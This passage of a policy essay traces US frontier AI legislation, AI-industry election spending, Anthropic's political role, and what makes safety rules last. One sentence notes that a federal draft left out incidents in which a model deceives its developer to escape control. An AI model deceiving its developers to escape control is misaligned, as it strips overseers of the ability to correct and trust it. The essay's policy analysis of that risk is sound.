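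Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report dangers. Wiener based it partly on a report that Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts, including Li. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. To get it passed, Wiener gave up the general duty to prevent harm, the shutdown requirement and, late in the session, outside audits.

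New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar process after the legislature had passed it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that an industry-backed group began running ads against Bores shortly before news emerged that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the bill. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law.

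| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main safety duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
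| **Maximum fine, first violation** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, or 100 times the maximum under SB 53. The 1852 steamboat law set the pressure a boiler had to withstand. SB 53 is more like a law that lets each owner choose the pressure, as long as the owner publishes the figure and sticks to it. SB 53 is still useful because a company that breaks a public safety promise now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment.

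### Who defended state laws

Members of Congress had meanwhile been trying to stop states from regulating AI. The groups that resisted were much larger than those that wrote SB 1047. In 2025, the AFL-CIO and 29 other labor organizations wrote to senators to oppose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove. The Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* lists the signers. They included the electricians', painters' and elevator constructors' unions, although construction unions have defended data centers. The office workers' union, whose president wants labor to oppose data centers, also signed. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups objected to the moratorium too.

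Few of the moratorium's opponents were mainly worried about catastrophe. In their letter, the unions warned about worker surveillance, automated firing, wage manipulation and deepfakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium, but the governors and unions had their own reasons to oppose it.

Fewer senators opposed the idea than the lopsided vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then abandoned the deal. Once it was clear the moratorium would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

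President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. In 2026 the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against the AI industry's money and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

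The administration still needed Congress to override the states. In March it published a framework calling for broad preemption and "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies (summarized in Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation*, 2026).

### From a three-year freeze to no preemption

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and exposed them to fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people used them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)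 reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft was stricter than those laws in some ways and weaker in others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody was harmed, but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) pointed out that state attorneys general could have helped enforce the law, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on the federal government. This was a good argument, given what happened to the silica rule after a change of president, but attorneys general could not have asked their own legislatures for anything stricter until the three years were up.

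Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Trahan's home state. Two weeks later, more than 130 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signers listed in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) include the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. They argued that only the states were protecting the public from AI, and that states had deliberately written their laws to fit together.

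They were right about frontier safety, since New York had just rewritten its law to match California's. Their claim is less true of AI in general, because states have passed various rules on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots, but the draft would have left most of those rules alone.

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft bill a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." The institute opposed the bill as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

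The sponsors moved in that direction when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 21, after seven weeks of comments. The bill replaced the general ban on state rules for development with preemption of three specific functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The government could also order a halt in an emergency, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed this version in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

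Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats won control of Congress in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals as of December 4, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

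- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who has long favored preemption, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

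The organized opposition probably had some influence on this change. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed their preemption clause a month after the letter, well before anyone had voted. The election may explain more of what happened next. SAFE's sponsors published their outline 16 days after it (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three bills is law, and Trump could veto any of them.

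The Trump administration has also become less hostile to safety requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Wiener had to drop an outside audit requirement to get SB 53 passed.

### Two networks of donors

Most of the election money on this issue went through two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one national rulebook. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger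 safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the second network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, while Amodei gave $1 million himself. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that gets $20 million for other work can move other donors' money into elections.

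Public First Action's other donors are hard to identify because the group does not have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes it for this. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future that also keeps its donors secret. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic's $20 million is a quarter of that, but Anthropic's staff and investors could have given some of the rest.

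Published totals for the whole election differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up donations and treats both networks as part of "Big AI". Leading the Future publicizes how much it has raised, as in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The writer Molly White tracks committee filings on her site, Citation Needed, and the headline total in her *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes cryptocurrency companies.

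| Total | Whose count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI companies together |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to both camps |
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future, reported by Axios | Money it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 |
| $80.8 million | Citation Needed | Money raised by Leading the Future and two affiliated super PACs |
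| $79 million | White's tracker, reported by Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks' spending in primaries |

Leading the Future's own figure is about $59 million higher than the figure in the filings. The gap might come from gifts to Build American AI or from pledges that donors had not yet paid.

By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by opposing groups like Leading the Future, according to Transformer figures quoted by Rogelberg. Consumer advocates in the 1960s and 1970s never had a comparable financial advantage over carmakers.

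### Manhattan and South Carolina

Much of the money went into one primary. Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, and Leading the Future made him its main target. Stan puts the group's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's support for him at about $15 million. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores, apparently because she includes other pro-safety groups. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks combined. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by any of these counts.

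Leading the Future ran ads attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for immigration enforcement, even though a Palantir co-founder was one of the network's donors. The ads suggest that the network did not expect Democratic voters to punish someone for regulating AI.

Bores finished second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, so Leading the Future got little for its money. Lasher told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He was the favorite to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

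Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made him famous, but at least $15 million of spending in support of him must have helped too.

Leading the Future may have mainly wanted to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning them not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. If so, the warning does not seem to have worked well, since members of Congress published the three strongest federal bills within six months of the primary.

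The network was much more cautious in the general election. When Sledge examined the AI groups' direct spending in late October, only 5% had gone to contested general election races. The network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, while White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

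White found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called, and had spent $74.7 million on the losers. But most of this was crypto money, including more than $64 million in Ohio. The AI groups' contributions she lists for those nine races total only about $7 million, and almost $1 million of that came from Public First's network, for a Republican in Alabama.

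Most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost their close races, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. The losses probably had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits opposition to data centers for the Democrats' victories, but few of those races were decided by rules for frontier models. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

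### What voters want and how much they care

Polls regularly find that most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A poll Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

Poll results depend on how the question is asked, especially when people know little about a bill. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047 and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. Both groups had to describe the bill to respondents first, and their descriptions were very different. Polls like these are better evidence of the public's general mood than of support for a particular law.

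Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters and 80% of them want stricter AI rules. If only one in a hundred of those supporters would change their vote over the issue, a politician who ignores them risks losing 2,400 votes. That could decide a close primary but would rarely decide a general election.

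Public opinion makes it easier for a politician to support a frontier AI law, but someone still has to do the organizing. Much of the money for that comes from a company that would have to obey the law.

### Anthropic as an ally

Producers have often helped to pass safety laws, as the straight whiskey makers did in 1906. Anthropic could benefit from regulation in an equally ordinary way. If one AI company would spend $200 million a year on safety testing whatever the law required, and its rival would spend nothing unless forced to, the first company has a $200 million disadvantage. A law that requires both to test their models removes that disadvantage at no extra cost to the first company. That company can sincerely support the law and also profit from it, and the public benefits because the rival starts testing.

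David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. SB 53 doesn't fit that accusation well. A law designed to protect Anthropic from competition would burden small companies most, but SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's main rivals above that threshold included Google and Meta, which could easily afford to comply.

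A bigger concern is that Anthropic has mostly supported laws it could easily accept. It asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 before giving the bill lukewarm support. When the New York legislature passed the stronger version of RAISE, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches. Anthropic welcomed the law after Hochul had cut the fines. It was already publishing safety plans when it endorsed SB 53, so that law was easy for it to support. Any of these positions might have been reasonable, but together they suggest that a campaign relying on Anthropic would have trouble asking for much more than these laws require.

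The SAFE AI Act will test Anthropic's support for safety rules, because it would let officials limit how quickly the company improves its models. Anthropic might support such limits if they bound its competitors equally. But it went public in November, and its new shareholders bought shares expecting rapid growth. Unions and women's clubs can also change their positions, but they usually have to persuade many members first, while Anthropic's leaders could end its donations quickly.

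Its money also has a political drawback. Lasher could treat the contest as two AI companies fighting over a seat, and voters who dislike the AI industry may not care which faction is paying. Carson, who opposed the June draft as the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also leads the Democratic arm of Public First's network, according to Citation Needed. That didn't weaken his objections to preemption, which many groups with no stake in Anthropic shared. But the overlap makes it easy for opponents to dismiss a safety campaign as one company's lobbying.

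Anthropic does not control the whole movement. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, called Anthropic unsafe just before the company's share sale, despite having received millions of dollars from a foundation whose main funder was an early Anthropic investor. The movement also has other funders. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded a super PAC that spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win a Democratic primary in Colorado, and Rutinel later won the seat. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a losing Republican candidate whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary.

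Anthropic therefore seems to be a fairly normal producer ally in an unusually thin coalition. The distillers of 1906 had women's clubs and doctors working for the same bill in most states. Unions, governors and parents have been as useful as those groups in protecting the states' right to regulate AI, and they would probably have beaten the 2025 moratorium without Anthropic. But they have put much less effort into deciding what a frontier AI law should require, leaving that work mostly to a few small nonprofits and Anthropic. The clearest exception is the teachers' union, which has called for a pause but also has a partnership with Anthropic.

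## How long safety rules last, and what that implies for AI

Few organized groups are working on what frontier AI laws should require, but a law can last without many active supporters, because its opponents may get used to it or lose interest. Older safety rules, and research on what happens to laws after they pass, give a rough idea of which AI rules will last.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who pushed | Main resource | Leverage | Focusing event | Business ally | Who watches enforcement | What eroded the rule |
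|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Engineers, insurers | Expertise | Disabling devices, refusing cover | Explosions | Boiler manufacturers | State and insurance inspectors | Engineers disabled the safety guard |
| Food and drugs (1906) | Women's clubs, chemists, doctors | Members, expertise | Little | Magazine exposés, *The Jungle* | Straight whiskey distillers | A small federal bureau | Court rulings, low fines |
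| Cars (1966) | Doctors, Nader, later insurers | Expertise, publicity | Lawsuits, damage to reputations | GM's investigation of Nader | Insurers | Insurers, consumer groups | Court defeats, few new standards |
| Mines (1969) | Miners, doctors | Members | Strikes | Farmington explosion | None | Union committees, federal inspectors | Union decline, the paused silica rule |
| AI at work | Unions | Members | Strikes, endorsements | None | None | Unions | Too early to tell |
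| AI in licensed professions | Professional groups | Expertise | Legal control of the work | None | None | State regulators | Amendments before passage (Oregon) |
| Companion chatbots | Parents, child-safety groups | Public sympathy | Lawsuits, ballot measures | Teenagers' deaths | OpenAI, on one ballot measure | Families who can sue | Amendments before passage |
| Data centers | Residents | Votes | Refusing permits, suing | None | None | Residents | Federal limits on lawsuits |
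| Frontier AI | Researchers, small nonprofits | Expertise, donations | Little | None | Anthropic | State officials, some employees | Amendments before passage |

Most of these groups already existed for another purpose. In the older cases, someone had usually drafted a bill or gathered the evidence before the event that got the law passed. Three of the four older campaigns also had help from businesses that expected to gain. The miners had no such help but had the most leverage, so a strong enough group may not need a business ally. Four cases are too few to be sure, and because all four campaigns won, they cannot show how often similar ones lose.

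Congress did not abolish any of the four main federal laws without replacing it. Most of the damage to them came from judges, from officials who stopped enforcing or updating them, and from the decline of the groups that had watched over the rules.

The cases differ most in who pays for that watching. Boiler owners pay through their insurance premiums, so nobody has to keep a political campaign going. The miners' safety committees exist only where there is a union. The 1906 Act depended on a bureau that Congress kept small.

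### How often laws and programs end

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms, summarized their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, so between a third and two-fifths would do so within a decade. Over the same period, its chance of ending outright was 1% a year. About 15% of programs ended within 20 years. At a constant 1% a year, 18% would have ended, so the risk must fall as programs age.

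Repeals are harder to count because the government publishes no list of them. Ragusa and Birkhead built one from old newspapers and reference books, as they describe in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015). They found 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012, fewer than one a year, according to *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), Patashnik's review of their later book in Washington Monthly. Ragusa and Birkhead then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate what makes a repeal more likely.

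The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs a law and then drops sharply. Repeal is most likely when the majority party in Congress is united and has just returned from a long time out of power. When Republicans took Congress in 1995, for example, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208%, turning a 2% chance into about 6%. For a party that had already held both chambers for a decade, greater unity made no difference. A law that one party passed alone is also more likely to be repealed than a law that passed with the same total number of votes, drawn from both parties.

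Repeals are difficult even for a determined majority. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, reports that across 60 years of bills, repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. The sponsor of a new law can win over wavering legislators by adding provisions they want, but a repeal mostly offers a choice between keeping the law and going back to what came before. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, examine the three biggest domestic repeal drives since 1900. The drive against Prohibition succeeded, but those against part of a 1947 labor law and the Affordable Care Act failed.

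These findings are encouraging, but they are not specifically about safety rules, and the figures on repeal leave out rules that officials stop enforcing. Even the Affordable Care Act lost several important parts. Scheffler (2024) attributes this partly to trade-offs between getting a law passed and making it last. California's SB 53 involved a similar trade-off when its author dropped outside audits to get the bill passed.

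### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is closer to the problem of safety rules. It follows six reforms that were meant to benefit the general public and had little support from powerful groups. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that most of them were badly weakened or almost disappeared, and not always through repeal. Patashnik calls one of the other ways "smothering", which means leaving a reform on the books while adding policies that defeat its purpose. (Kelman led one of the six reforms, an overhaul of government purchasing, and agrees with Patashnik's mixed verdict on it.)

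Airline deregulation lasted. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system, and drove the airlines that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines appeared, and companies invested in routes that made sense only under the new rules. By contrast, Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health program for older Americans, after only a year. People had to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would get later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and they protested. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* points out that this repeal does not fit all of Ragusa's conditions.

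Patashnik chose these cases for what they could explain, so they don't show how likely a reform is to survive. His explanation is policy feedback, in which a rule in force creates or weakens the groups that will defend it. Carmakers, for example, had less reason to fight the airbag requirement once they had redesigned their cars. Patashnik thinks organized groups matter more in the long run than polls taken when a law passes. He also warns that policies with diffuse benefits and heavy costs for a few are likely to run into trouble, and most safety rules fit that description.

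*How long do policy changes matter?*, which looks mainly at American state referendums, finds no evidence of policy feedback, in which policies create their own support. A better explanation for its results is that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote. Such inattention would help a safety rule last if companies lost interest too, but a company that pays to comply every year has a reason to keep thinking about the rule. Safety rules may therefore need organized defenders more than most referendum measures do.

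### Four rules that did not last

The federal ergonomics rule was meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work. Elizabeth Dole, who had earlier issued the airbag rule, first raised the idea in 1990 as labor secretary. The dates that follow are from OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2001). OSHA published the rule in November 2000, and it took effect on January 16, 2001, four days before President Clinton left office. The Senate voted to repeal it on March 6 and the House on March 7. President Bush signed the repeal on March 20, nine weeks after the rule took effect.

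OSHA's ergonomics rule would have covered 102 million workers, according to ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ERGO RULE* (2001), and 51 trade groups formed a coalition against it. The government estimated that it would cost employers $4.5 billion a year, while business groups said the cost could reach $100 billion. Unions lobbied hard for the rule and held news conferences with injured workers, but most employers did not have to comply until October, so few workers yet had protections to lose.

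The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Overturns Ergonomics Rules on Worker Safety* reports that the Senate voted 56 to 44 to repeal the rules. Normally, 44 senators could have blocked the repeal with a filibuster, but Republicans used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent regulations by simple majority. AFL-CIO president John Sweeney was furious with the six Democrats who voted for repeal. But even if all six had voted against it, Vice President Cheney could have broken the 50–50 tie. The unions also needed at least one Republican vote, and they had no leverage over any Republican senator.

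The Review Act also bars an agency from later issuing a "substantially similar" rule, as Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (2001) explains, so a rule repealed this way is harder to bring back than most. The ergonomics rule was the first to be repealed under the Act. Republicans used the Act to cancel 16 regulations early in Trump's first term, according to NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden’s Agenda?*, and the Harvard Law Review counts 22 disapprovals in the first year of his second term.

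**President Biden's AI order** of October 2023 required AI developers to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, as he had promised during the campaign (Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025)). This ended the reporting requirement, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*.

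The order's defenders were mostly researchers and former officials. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that revoking it showed less concern for privacy, civil rights and safety. Unions also had some stake in the order, because supporting workers was one of its stated goals. But none of these groups could do Trump much political harm, and he could revoke the order without a vote in Congress.

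**Europe's high-risk duties.** In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply within days, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. More than 100 civil society groups and unions had objected to the wider package containing the delay when the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. They could lobby members of the European Parliament, but insisting on the original date was hard when the technical standards were not ready. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had begun to apply in 2025 and were not postponed, perhaps because companies were already complying with them.

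**Anthropic's pause commitment.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said from 2023 that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments were moving slowly, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

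Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports. They came to prefer the new policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, although the company still largely judges its own progress. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. They could damage its reputation, but they had no contract or law to enforce.

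Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is also a good argument for legislation, since a law would bind its rivals too. Williams and Freund make this point and think the company should push harder for stronger rules.

### How the AI laws compare

The older cases, the research and these four failures suggest six conditions that help a rule last:

1. Ending it takes the agreement of more than one person. A president can revoke an order and a company can withdraw a promise, but repealing a statute takes a legislature.
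2. It takes effect before its opponents next win power.
3. An organized group would lose something specific without it, as boiler insurers and their inspectors would.
4. People outside the government can discover violations and act on them.
5. Its opponents are divided, because both parties voted for it or because some companies prefer it.
6. Someone can update it. The steamboat law required a safety device that hardly anyone used by the end, and Congress took until 1871 to change it. Engineers can revise the boiler code without waiting for Congress.

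These conditions come from only a few cases, and a rule could meet most of them and still fail. They are most useful for finding an AI law's weak points.

| Condition | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | Pending federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for one person to end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if passed |
| Takes effect early | Yes, January 2026 | Fairly, January 2027 | Partly | Not SAFE, mostly after 18 months |
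| A group would lose something specific | Hardly | A new state office | Certification firms | Testing organizations, under MONITOR |
| Outsiders can act on violations | Some employees | Hardly | Consumer groups, in some cases | Perhaps, under SAFE |
| Opponents are divided | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not much |
| Someone can update it | Mainly the legislature | Partly | Yes | Probably |

California probably won't repeal SB 53, because the law costs large developers little and Anthropic endorsed it. It is more likely to stay in force but matter less. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety plan, but the company may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally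 dangerous models with less computing, the law will cover fewer dangerous models unless the legislature lowers the threshold. Only the state attorney general can seek fines under the law.

The RAISE Act has most of the same weaknesses, but it also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee AI developers. Officials whose jobs depend on a law have a reason to defend it, as Harvey Wiley did with the food law, though his example shows that a small office can do little against hostile courts and superiors. The most serious threat to both state laws is a federal law that overrides them. The unions, governors and parents who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium might defeat another one, but most of them were protecting other state laws and might accept a deal that gave up only the frontier AI laws.

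The EU AI Act is harder to repeal than either, because the Commission would have to propose the repeal and both the Parliament and the member governments would have to agree. That process protects the Act less well against postponement, since the 2026 delay went through it. European consumer organizations can sue collectively over some violations, so the Act has outside enforcers that the American laws mostly lack. But these groups are better placed to deal with a faulty product than with the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon.

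The federal bills would require more than the state laws, but they might be less durable. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would have the riskiest start date. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president could leave posts empty or tell officials not to use their powers. Regulations that the Commerce Department finished after about August 2028 would also be exposed to the Congressional Review Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains that this law lets a new Congress cancel an outgoing president's late rules without facing that president's veto.

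A shorter delay and more Republican votes would both help. So would leaving state laws in place, as all three bills do, because states could keep enforcing them if the federal system stopped working. Organizations that earned money by testing models under the MONITOR Act would also lose business if Congress repealed it, so they would probably defend it. But they should not depend on fees from the developers they test, or they may become as lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

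### Building defenders into a rule

A legislature can also deliberately create defenders for a rule by giving people outside the government a reason and a way to enforce it. Companies know this, so such provisions can make a bill harder to pass. Some of these options depend on workers much more than others do.

**Rights to sue.** Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets people sue companies for collecting their fingerprints or face scans without consent. They can claim at least $1,000 for a violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and no attorney general brought a case under it for more than a decade. (The first one did eventually win $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company.)

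A right to sue is less useful for preventing a catastrophe. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, no one has an injury to sue over. After a catastrophe, the company may be unable to pay. A legislature could let any resident ask a court to make a developer follow its plan, but companies would fear lawsuits over trivial mistakes. Illinois reduced the damages available under its own law in 2024, after a court ruling exposed one restaurant chain to claims that the company estimated at $17 billion. Still, a right to sue does not depend on anyone's job, and AI should make it cheaper for small groups to go to court.

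**Mandatory insurance.** American nuclear plants have had to carry liability insurance since 1957. Each site now has about $500 million of private cover, and plant owners would share further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The insurers inspect the plants, much as boiler insurers inspect boilers. Insurance would keep working if workers lost their leverage, because insurers' power comes from their capital and the owner's need for cover.

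But an insurer cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and an inspection costing $5 million would halve that chance. The inspection would save society an expected $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would save only $500,000, so it would not pay for the inspection. British boiler insurers had the same problem with their £100 policies. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing catastrophic AI risks. Mandatory insurance would therefore work better for ordinary AI accidents than for catastrophes, unless the law also required the inspections.

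**Public funding for consumer representatives.** Congress rejected a federal consumer agency in 1978, but some states fund smaller versions of the idea. California makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to the utility commission's decisions. A 0.01% fee on $200 billion of combined annual revenue from AI developers would raise $20 million a year, roughly what Public Citizen takes in. The money would pay for people to read safety reports, comment on standards and challenge weak enforcement in court.

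Such groups may become cautious about criticizing whoever approves their funding. In California, the commission decides whether a group's contribution deserves payment, even when the group has criticized the commission. A fixed fee and an independent board would reduce the problem, but a hostile legislature could still abolish both. Funded representatives don't need the leverage that workers have, but they do need a government with some reason to listen to the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that governments would continue to have such a reason.

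The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. A similar program would do little under SB 53, whose maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, and an engineer at a leading AI company may own shares worth far more. The rewards would have to come from much larger fines or a separate fund.

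They would also have to make up for smaller teams. If a team shrank from 200 engineers to 20, each engineer's chance of reporting a dangerous project would have to rise from 1% to almost 10% for the overall chance of a report to stay the same. A reward might achieve that, but it cannot help if nobody on the project understands what the AI agents are doing.

Mine workers' safety committees can close a hazardous section under the union's contract, and in Sweden a safety representative can stop dangerous work until a government inspector decides. An elected committee at an AI company could similarly see safety test results and delay a release until a regulator had looked at them. But miners were protecting themselves, while a dangerous AI model might mainly harm people outside the company. Employees who own shares would also lose money from a delay, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their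 chief executive against the board.

This option depends most on workers. A committee would not lose its legal power to delay a release just because its members became easier to replace, but a company with very few engineers could choose them for their loyalty. Employees would also have to win this power while the companies still need them, as DeepMind's organizers have argued about unions.
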